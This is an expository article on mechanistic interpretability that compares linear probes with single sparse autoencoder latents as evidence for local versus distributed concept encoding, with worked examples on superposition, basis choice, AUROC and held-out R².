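# Linear probes and sparse dictionary latents as tests of whether a neural network encodes a concept locally or in distributed form

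## Background: activations, linear probes and sparse dictionaries

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two methods from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Both are used to find out what information a network holds in its internal state. A linear probe is a simple predictor trained on labelled examples. It uses the numbers inside a network processing a sentence to estimate, for example, whether the sentence is in French or what year the person it names died. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. It rewrites the same numbers as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and researchers then look for entries that stand for something recognisable. Researchers often apply both methods to the same concept and compare how well each predicts it. When the probe predicts the concept well but every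 individual SAE entry predicts it badly, researchers often take this to mean that the network represents the concept across many places rather than in one.

### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights set by training and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one list per token at every layer. An activation vector is the list at one layer for one token, or for one whole input such as an image. Its length varies with the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers, while the Llama-2 models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) have vectors of 4,096 to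 8,192.

Each entry of the vector is a coordinate, and a coordinate in the network's own basis (the set of axes along which the network stores its numbers) is called a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for layers whose design makes those axes special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The residual stream, the running total to which the layers of a language model add their results, has no such design. If all its axes were rotated and the weights that read from it undid the rotation, the model would behave identically but have different coordinates.

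The more general unit is therefore the direction. An activation vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries, and a direction is an arrow of length 1 in that space, which generally mixes many neurons. To measure how far a vector x reaches along a direction w, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the products: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) summarises a central conjecture of the field, the linear representation hypothesis, as the claim that networks encode many human-understandable concepts as directions. On this view, the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. With word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen".

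### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers need probes and dictionaries to find concepts in a network because not every concept has its own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A high activation on the first neuron does not show which of the four kinds of text is present.

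The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

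Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, along each neighbouring direction. Interference matters less when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out small false readings. Longer vectors also help, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that once concepts outnumber neurons, some neurons must serve several concepts, by the pigeonhole principle.

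It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one input, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

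Superposition also limits what any linear read-out can do. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) estimates that when a hundred out of a million concepts are present at once, a nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 numbers, while a linear method would need about 20,000, even with some error allowed. A typical activation vector has 4,096 numbers, enough for the nonlinear method but too few for the linear one. However, these estimates are for recovering all the concepts together, and a linear probe for one chosen concept can still do very well.

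### How researchers fit a linear probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes under that name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks without changing the networks. In one of these, ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers.

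The procedure has changed little since. Take the concept "this word begins with S", which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied along with the other 25 letters. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts about the first letter of a word and stored the activation vector at the word's token. The spelling supplied the label. They set a fifth of the examples aside for testing and fitted the probe on the rest. For an activation vector x the probe computes a single score,

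s = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight for every coordinate and b is a constant offset. For a yes/no concept, logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and chooses w and b so as to make the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones as small as possible. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false bottoms in which the fit could get stuck, so the result does not depend on a lucky starting point.

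Quantities call for a different fit. Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and works through Llama-2, stored the vector at the last token of each name, and predicted latitude and longitude, or a date, by ridge regression. This method minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A stacks the activation vectors, Y holds the true values and W the weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and they chose it by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training set and checking on the rest. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses the same method with a fitted offset, trying twenty values of λ between 0.01 and 1,000. On names not used to train the probe, the largest Llama-2 model gave an R² (the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts) of 0.911 for places around the world and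 0.359 for places in New York City. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) closely reproduces the New York result for the smallest model, reporting 0.218 against the published 0.219.

Scoring on held-out data is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, and Alain and Bengio warn that a measurement from such a probe would be meaningless. A good held-out score shows that a linear rule can extract the label from the vector, but not how the label's information got there or whether the network uses it. Alain and Bengio found that even in a small, untrained digit-recognition network, probes on the layers brought the test error down from 8% to 2%, because random transformations of an image can already make its class easier to separate.

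### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE uses the same stored activation vectors but no labels. It is trained to reconstruct each vector from a few directions in a large learned set called the dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) write the steps as follows.

1. The encoder computes one score per dictionary entry, a = W(x − c), where c is a learned offset. (An older version adds a second offset to the scores.)
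2. A selection rule sets most scores to zero. The older version uses the ReLU function, which replaces every negative score with zero. The top-k rule keeps the k largest scores and discards the others.
3. What remains is the sparse code z. Each of its coordinates is a latent, and most latents are zero on most inputs.
4. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its value: x̂ = c + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …
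5. The reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the rebuilt vector lies from the original, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

With ReLU alone, the SAE could use hundreds of latents at once, so the loss includes a second term, λ‖z‖₁, which penalises the sum of the latent activations. This penalty also shrinks every active latent towards zero. The top-k rule needs no such term. Newer variants learn a threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) or limit the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs (BatchTopK). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes many more.

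For example, suppose the activation vector is x = (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary has three directions, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with no offsets. The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with x, which gives 3.1, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. A top-k rule with k = 1 keeps only the largest score, so the code is z = (0, 0, 4.98). The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984), so a single latent reconstructs x almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.112² + 0.084², or about 0.02.

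Suppose the concept is the amount of f₁ in the vector. A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 3.1. The latent for f₁ is zero, but the rebuilt vector still contains 2.988 of that direction because the third latent contributes it. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore caution against taking an inactive coordinate to mean that the information is absent.

Two papers applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the small Pythia models and found the latents easier to interpret, by an automated score, than neurons or the output of older decomposition methods. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, focusing on one with 4,096. By the following year, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Without countermeasures,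 up to 90% of the latents in large SAEs stopped activating altogether. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by adding a loss term that reactivates these latents.

The 2023 papers call the learned coordinates "features", a word others apply to the concepts the network itself uses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* separates the two meanings. This distinction matters because researchers are usually trying to find out whether a given latent matches one of the network's concepts.

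### The two side by side, and the inference from their scores

| | Linear probe | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict the concept | Rebuild activation vectors from few latents |
| Role of the labels | They shape every weight | They serve only to pick the latent afterwards |
| Coordinates in the prediction | The whole activation vector | One coordinate of the sparse code |

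Labels are also used with latents, but only after the dictionary has been trained. For each of 61 yes/no tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a single-input logistic regression to each latent in turn and recorded the best result. With thousands or millions of latents to choose from, some will score well by chance, so careful researchers choose the latent on one part of the data and score it on another.

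Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*, applied linear probes and a sparse dictionary to PolarBERT, a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT's activation vector has 256 coordinates, and the dictionary has 1,024 latents, of which about 16 are active per event. Probes predicted measures of how elongated or compact the pattern of light was with a held-out R² between 0.46 and 0.65. They predicted the size of the network's error with an AUROC of 0.925, which means that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one 92.5% of the time. No single latent passed validation for either the shape of the light pattern or the size of the error.

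A latent passed only if it still separated the two classes after the researchers matched events on pulse count, total charge and three other variables. A latent that failed this strict test may still have carried part of the signal. The researchers cautiously conclude that the network holds information about the shape of the light pattern "without localizing it in one tested SAE coordinate". They make a stronger claim about event quality and brightness, describing an axis "spread across many sparse coordinates".

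Work that evaluates dictionaries uses similar reasoning. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests what it calls concept localization by making predictions from the top one or five latents on six image datasets and 113 language tasks. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include a similar test among their eight measures of a dictionary. They run it with one, two and five latents and focus on the result for one, though they allow that a concept may be distributed across several.

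Written out, the inference runs:

1. A linear probe on the whole activation vector predicts the concept well on held-out data.
2. No single latent of a sparse dictionary trained on the same activations predicts it well.
3. Therefore the network encodes the concept in distributed form.

The second line is about one dictionary, and the third is about the network. Inferring the third from the second requires a further premise, that if the network encoded the concept locally in some basis, the dictionary would contain a latent for it that was active whenever the concept was present.

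## What "localised" and "distributed" mean

Psychologists and computer scientists first drew the distinction between local and distributed codes in the 1980s, for networks in which the obvious coordinates were the units themselves. Researchers now apply the same terms to directions and dictionary latents, and a concept can be localised in one set of coordinates but distributed in another.

### Where the terms come from

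Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast local and distributed representations in networks of simple units. A local representation uses one unit for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. These two properties can occur separately. For example, a polysemantic neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars serves more than one concept, but the network might still represent cats' faces with that neuron alone.

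Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, training changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns of activity over the same units, the network will also come to link gorillas with onions. Hinton and colleagues then divide the units into a group whose activity is the same for every ape and a group that distinguishes the apes from one another. Each animal is now represented across all the units, but the property "is an ape" is represented by only one group. Whether a representation counts as local or distributed therefore depends on whether the question is about a whole input or one of its properties, and comparisons of probes and latents are about properties. Most SAEs use several latents to reconstruct any one activation vector, but that does not make each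 concept in it distributed.

Spreading a representation over many units can also reduce the number of units needed. Suppose a layer records the position of a dot in a space of k dimensions. If each of n units covers its own small zone, the number of positions the layer can distinguish along a line grows only with the kth root of n. With larger, overlapping zones, a dot activates many units at once, and together they indicate its position more precisely than any one of them could. The accuracy is then proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, where r is the radius of a zone, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding, and warn that it fails when many dots are close together. Neuroscientists use the term population coding, for instance when they estimate the direction of an arm movement from many neurons that each respond to a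 wide range of directions.

Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, likewise treats concepts as patterns over many units. On his account, a single unit has no meaning by itself and plays only a small part in representing many different things. The grandmother-cell hypothesis, named after an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, is at the other extreme. Neuroscientists have found a human neuron that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. However, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, point out that the participant saw only about 100 images. By one estimate, another 50 to 150 images would also have activated the neuron.

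In a small artificial network, researchers can avoid this objection by presenting every input. Gale and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500 strings of bits into ten classes. They counted a hidden neuron as a local code for a class if every member of the class activated it more strongly than every other input did, or if every member activated it less strongly. Usually no more than a tenth of the hidden neurons met this criterion. It is weaker than "one unit for each entity", because one neuron must be enough to identify the class but other neurons may also encode it.

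Hinton and colleagues found it hard to separate local from distributed representations, because many units are active in a local network too if the unit for a concept activates the units for similar concepts. The weaker sense of the terms is the useful one for comparing a probe with the best single latent. In this sense, a concept is localised in a set of coordinates if one of them is enough to predict it well, and distributed if a good prediction takes several. Measures such as k90, the number of selected latents needed to reach 90% of the score of a probe on all of them, make this a matter of degree.

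### One concept in several sets of coordinates

A hypothetical layer of four neurons encodes whether a text is French and whether it is a legal document or a chat message. French text adds 1 to every neuron, which is the same as adding 2 along the direction u = (½, ½, ½, ½). Legal text adds 1 to neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts 1 from neurons 3 and 4, and chat does the reverse. Two dictionaries, A and B, reconstruct the resulting vectors exactly.

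| Text | Four neurons | Reading along u | Active latents in A | Active latents in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, legal | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | "French" 2, "legal" 2 | "French legal" 2.83 |
| French, chat | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 2 | "French" 2, "chat" 2 | "French chat" 2.83 |
| Other, legal | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | "legal" 2 | "legal" 2 |
| Other, chat | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | "chat" 2 | "chat" 2 |

No cut-off on neuron 1 separates French from other text, because its activation is 0 for a French chat and 1 for a legal text in another language. The same is true of the other three neurons. Along the direction u, every French text has a value of 2 and every other text has a value of 0. The concept is therefore distributed across the four neurons but localised on u.

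Whether a concept is localised over latents depends on the dictionary. Dictionary A contains u itself, so its "French" latent is active on exactly the French texts. Dictionary B contains the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), one for each kind of French text, so either latent alone misses half of the French texts. The concept is therefore spread over two latents in B, although the network is the same. B is also sparser, since it reconstructs every text from one latent, while A needs two for a French text. An SAE with room for a fourth direction could thus lower its sparsity penalty by splitting a concept that lies on a single direction in the network.

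The number of neurons needed to predict the concept also depends on what else the layer encodes. In the table, the sum of neurons 1 and 3 is 2 for French text and 0 for other text, so two neurons are enough. Suppose instead that two more concepts lie along (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), and that all four concepts vary independently with equal variance. Each neuron then mixes the four concepts in equal parts. One neuron predicts the French concept with an R² of 0.25, two with 0.5, three with 0.75, and all four with 1.

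A linear probe for "French" would find u, but it would return a single direction however the layer encoded the concept, because its score is w·x + b and the weights w define one direction. If neuron 1 alone held the concept, the weights would be (1, 0, 0, 0) up to scale, and the predictions could be just as good. If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along w, that coordinate alone gives the probe's score, up to a scale factor and an offset. Every concept that a linear probe can predict is therefore localised in some basis, so a good probe score alone is not evidence that the concept is distributed.

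In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a two-neuron network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so one neuron holds 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and the other holds 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. Someone trying to match each input to a single neuron would conclude that the network does not represent the inputs separately. Geiger and colleagues call this conclusion spurious because the choice of basis was arbitrary, and rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives each input its own axis. They trace the idea to Smolensky's chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's two-volume collection (1986), which also contains the definitions by Hinton and colleagues.

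Rotation alone cannot undo superposition. When a network stores five concepts as a pentagon in two dimensions, no two of their directions are at right angles, so no rotation of the two axes can line up with more than one of them. A dictionary can have five directions in the same plane, so each concept can have its own coordinate. A dictionary can therefore localise some sets of concepts that no rotation of the neuron axes can localise together, even though a suitable rotation could localise any one of them.

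### Four kinds of spread

Even with the coordinates fixed, "distributed" can describe four different situations, and not all of them would make a probe predict the concept well while every individual latent predicts it poorly.

In the French example with four independent concepts, an exact prediction requires all the neurons together. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, give the example of a letter that a computer stores as eight bits. The code for A is 01000001 and the code for C is 01000011, so they differ in one bit, and no single bit identifies either letter. A linear rule can detect A by adding the two bits that should be 1 and subtracting the six that should be 0, because only A reaches the maximum of 2. Researchers usually have this situation in mind when they infer a distributed code from a probe that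 performs well and latents that perform poorly.

Linear probes also fail on some joint codes. Hinton and colleagues describe a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose each letter has its own unit and a linear probe gives each unit a weight. To recognise the words, w + i and l + e must both exceed a cut-off, while w + e and l + i must both fall below it. But each pair of sums has the same total, w + i + l + e, so no choice of weights works. The units together determine whether a string is a word, but this can't be read from any single unit or by a linear probe.

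Redundancy is nearly the opposite, because many coordinates carry the concept and any one of them is enough. Gale and colleagues found signs of it when they trained their networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. The average number of local codes rose from 18 without dropout to 74 at 90% dropout. Since there were only ten classes, several neurons must have coded for the same class. They suggest that duplicates protect against noise. At 20% dropout, a class spread over all the neurons always loses a fifth of its information, while a class held by one neuron survives four times out of five and otherwise disappears. With a second copy, it would disappear only 4% of the time, if the two neurons drop out independently. However, the networks trained at 20% dropout averaged only 16 local codes, slightly fewer than without dropout, so the increase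 appeared only at higher rates.

A probe's weights do not show which of these two situations holds. If four neurons each hold an exact copy of a concept, ridge regression weights them equally and returns the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), just as it does for the French concept. But a single neuron predicts the copied concept with an R² of 1, and the French concept with an R² of only 0.25 when that concept shares the layer with three others. Only a test of single coordinates distinguishes the two cases. A weak best latent therefore rules out exact copies among the latents, but not noisy ones. Noisy copies predict the concept poorly one at a time and well when a probe averages them, even though removing any one copy would matter little to the probe.

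Redundancy can make a simple code look complicated. Reing and colleagues, who search for groups of neurons that jointly influence a network's output, construct a function of five variables, each either 1 or −1, that occur in only four combinations. On those four, the output equals the third variable, the fourth variable, and the product of the first two. A researcher could therefore correctly describe the function as either a local code or a joint code. To deal with this redundancy, Reing and colleagues discard any variable that simpler combinations already account for.

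A concept may also need several dimensions. The position of a dot on a page takes two numbers, and no rotation of the axes reduces them to one. Such a concept can still occupy a small part of the network, perhaps two coordinates out of thousands. Linear probes handle it by fitting a separate direction for each number, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for latitude and longitude, but this works badly for some concepts that lie on curves.

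Finally, a concept can be spread over tokens or layers. In "the film was not good", the vector at "good" may at an early layer represent only the word itself, with the negation still at the token before it. The two vectors together then contain the information that the verdict is negative before either does alone. Hinton and colleagues describe a similar arrangement on a larger scale. In their network for "chimpanzees like onions", one module holds the agent and another the patient, and each animal or food is a pattern over all the units of its module. They call such codes "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Spread over tokens or layers cannot explain why a probe beats a latent when both use the same layer and token, because neither has access to information held elsewhere, and missing it would lower both scores.

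### The dispute over the right basis

If a concept can be local in one set of coordinates and distributed in another, researchers need a reason to prefer one set. The main candidates are neurons, the latents of a learned dictionary, and subspaces chosen to fit a particular task. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), on how SAEs relate to the geometry of concepts, cites a 2024 paper by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues titled *Local vs distributed representations: What is the right basis for interpretability?*

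The argument for neurons is that they are part of the network, so nobody has to train a second model to find them. Gale and colleagues found that training sometimes puts a concept on one neuron, but these local codes were a small minority even in simple networks trained on data built to have an obvious shortcut for each class. The residual stream of a language model has no special axes. Geiger and colleagues also object that there is no reason to assume in advance that different variables occupy separate groups of neurons.

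A learned dictionary can have more directions than the layer has neurons, as superposition requires. Because its training uses no concept labels, a latent that matches "French" is some evidence that the activations themselves have this structure. But the training objective rewards good reconstruction and sparsity, and a dictionary can achieve both without matching human concepts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in SAEs trained on image models. They had a language model describe what activates a latent, then use the description to predict the latent's activations on other images. They scored latents as more interpretable when the predictions were more accurate, and checked the method in a user study. The scores did not correlate with the standard measures of a dictionary's quality, and those measures did not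 correlate with one another. The paper also lists earlier studies that disagree about whether SAE latents are more interpretable than neurons or too unstable to rely on. When a dictionary has no good latent for a concept, the reason may therefore be a flaw in the dictionary.

Geiger and colleagues start with a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour on a task, then use gradient descent to find a rotation under which parts of the activation vector correspond to the algorithm's variables. They test the match by swapping those parts between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This search can succeed even when a dictionary has no suitable latent. But it covers only variables that the researcher has already thought of, and because the subspaces for different variables must be at right angles, it cannot separate more variables than the layer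 has dimensions.

Even a subspace that matches perfectly may not contain what it seems to. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide, for four inputs w, x, y and z, whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. In both, they found subspaces for which every swap had the predicted effect. In the first network, the parts for "w equals x" and "y equals z" could not be broken down any further. But in the language model, the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", turned out to hold the identities of the two words side by side.

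## How AUROC and held-out R² score a latent and a probe

A concept counts as localised if a single coordinate predicts it well enough. Researchers mostly measure this with AUROC for yes/no concepts and held-out R² for quantities such as a date or a latitude. Both measures suit a probe, whose output varies from input to input. A latent is zero on most inputs, so it can score low even if it never activates on an input that lacks the concept.

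### What the two measures count

AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If s₊ and s₋ are the two scores, the formula in *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, which evaluates predictions about genetic variants, amounts to

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋).

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives above a cut-off against the share of negatives above it, as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

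AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this as one of the measure's advantages. However, AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a probe gives every French text a probability of 0.52 and every other text 0.51, its AUROC is 1, although the probabilities barely differ between the two groups.

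R² depends on the size of the errors. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define it as a comparison with a baseline that ignores the input and always predicts the average of the training data:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of the baseline).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that only matches the baseline has an R² of 0. On training data, a least-squares model with an offset cannot score below 0, because the baseline is one of the possible fits. On new data, R² has no lower limit.

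Predictions on the wrong scale can have a poor or negative R². If we score the probabilities 0.52 and 0.51 directly against labels of 1 and 0, the R² is only 0.02, but if we first fit a slope and an offset, it is 1. *A Review and Tutorial of Machine Learning Methods*, a guide to predicting traits from the microbiome, calls such rescaling straightforward for predictions with a constant or proportional bias, but recommends comparing models by the correlation between prediction and target instead. Latents always need rescaling before we compute R², because their activations are in arbitrary units rather than years or degrees.

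Overfitting is another way. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) derives a formula for the expected held-out R² of ordinary least squares. With its design factor set to 1 and some very small terms left out, the formula is

expected R² ≈ ρ² − (1 − ρ²)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1),

where p is the number of predictors, n is the number of examples and ρ² is the share of variance that the best linear model would explain with unlimited data. Take a probe on 256 coordinates with 1,000 examples. If ρ² is 0.5, the probe can expect to score only 0.33, and if ρ² is 0.2, it can expect −0.08. With 10,000 examples the second figure rises to 0.18. A single latent has p = 1 and loses almost nothing. Without regularisation, a small data set can therefore make a probe look no better than a latent even when the whole activation vector holds far more information.

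Noise in the labels limits how high R² can go. If a quarter of the variance in a set of human ratings comes from disagreement between raters that is unrelated to the text, no model of the text can be expected to score above 0.75. AUROC and R² can also both miss relations that rise and then fall. *Effect of non-linearity of a predictor* reports that a U-shaped relation pulls AUROC towards 0.5. A latent that is most active for dates around 1900 would be a poor predictor of "before or after 1900" and, in a linear model, of the year itself, even though its activation depends on the date.

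### A latent that is never wrong but scores 0.70

Suppose we record only whether a latent is on or off, and it is on for a share r of the positive examples and a share f of the negative ones. If we pair each positive example with each negative one, every pair falls into one of four cases.

| Positive example | Negative example | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | r(1 − f) | 1 |
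| on | on | rf | ½ |
| off | off | (1 − r)(1 − f) | ½ |
| off | on | (1 − r)f | 0 |

Multiplying each share by its credit and adding the results gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (r − f)/2.

*Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper about models of where species live, explains that ties produce diagonal segments in the ROC curve and that the area under the resulting curve equals the pair-counting estimate. The curve for an on/off latent has a single corner, joined to the two ends by straight lines.

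Suppose a latent is active on 40 of 100 French texts and on none of 100 other texts. Its precision, the share of its activations that are correct, is 1, and its AUROC is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70. To find its R², we label French texts 1 and the others 0 and fit a regression on the latent. When the latent is active, the regression predicts 1, with no error. When it is inactive, 60 of the remaining 160 texts are French, so the best prediction is 0.375 and the mean squared error on these texts is 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. The mean squared error over all 200 texts is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the baseline, so R² is 0.25. Both scores are low despite the perfect precision because the latent is inactive on most French texts.

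Graded activations do not raise the AUROC here, because they can only break ties between a positive and a negative that both activate the latent, and no negative does. In general, if a latent is active on a share r of the positives and f of the negatives, such pairs make up a share rf of the total. Breaking their ties adds at most rf/2, so the latent's AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + r/2. To reach 0.95, a latent must be active on at least 90% of the positives. A probe has no such ceiling, because it gives almost every input a different score.

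Very different latents can have the same AUROC. All of the following are for balanced classes.

| Active on positives | Active on negatives | Precision | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The top row could describe one of several precise latents that divide the concept between them, and the middle row a single noisy latent. A score of 0.70 is fair for either if the goal is to detect every French text. But the two latents are evidence for different ways the network might encode French, and researchers need the precision and the share of positives covered to tell them apart.

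AUROC also stays the same when positives become rarer, because each comparison involves one positive and one negative. A latent that is active on 40% of positives and 1% of negatives has an AUROC of 0.695 whatever the class balance. But if positives fall from half of the inputs to 1%, the share of the latent's activations that are on positives falls from 98% to 29%, and R² falls from 0.23 to 0.11.

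Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues searched the neutrino network PolarBERT for latents that separate clean events from events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector does not fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise. Besides AUROC, they report enrichment, which is how much more common clean events are among the top 1% of a latent's activations than in the whole sample. Latents 640 and 946 had almost the same enrichment, 15.4 and 15.2. But latent 640 was active on 13.9% of events and had an AUROC of 0.913, while latent 946 was active on only 1.4% and had an AUROC of 0.601. Sparsity was one reason to reject latent 946. Another was that its AUROC fell to 0.510 in the strictest comparison of similar events.

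Even latent 640 ranked events poorly. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used it to select the events whose direction the network had estimated best, but it was zero on 86% of events and so could not order them. Any selection that kept more than about 14% of the events was no better than the unselected sample.

### The best of a thousand useless latents

Searching a dictionary for the best latent raises the winning score even if no latent carries any information. For an uninformative score without ties, *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives the variance of AUROC as

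(n₀ + n₁ + 1)/(12 n₀n₁),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 of each, this is 101/30,000, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.058. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,024 uninformative scores would therefore reach about 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.058, or 0.69, almost the same as the French latent that was never wrong.

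With a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the figure would be about 0.75. It falls quickly with more examples, and with 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives the best of 1,024 latents reaches only about 0.52. Latents in a real dictionary are also not fully independent, so searching them amounts to fewer separate attempts than there are latents.

The calculation assumes that every input gets a different score, as it would from a probe or a dense latent. Ties lower the standard error for sparse latents. If a latent is active on 20 of the 100 examples, the standard error falls to about 0.04. If it is active on only five, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.55, which it reaches when all five are positives. This happens by chance about 2.8% of the time, so about 29 of 1,024 such latents would reach the maximum. The most inflated scores in a search therefore tend to come from the latents that are active most often.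 *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) treats the general case and accounts for the probability of ties.

A latent chosen for its high score may owe part of that score to chance, so it should be scored on examples that were not used to choose it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose candidates from 69,632 events and scored them on a separate 59,648, without reselecting latents or adjusting thresholds. With so many events, chance had little effect on the scores. The AUROC of latent 640 went from 0.913 to 0.911, and that of latent 195, which responds to auxiliary pulses, went from 0.832 to 0.840.

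Choosing the latent on one set of data and scoring it on another removes the inflation, but the choice can still be wrong. When the first set is small, a latent that isn't the best in the dictionary can score highest by chance. Its held-out score is then an unbiased estimate of its own performance but an underestimate of the best latent's. This exaggerates the gap between the best latent and the probe, so the concept looks more distributed than it is.

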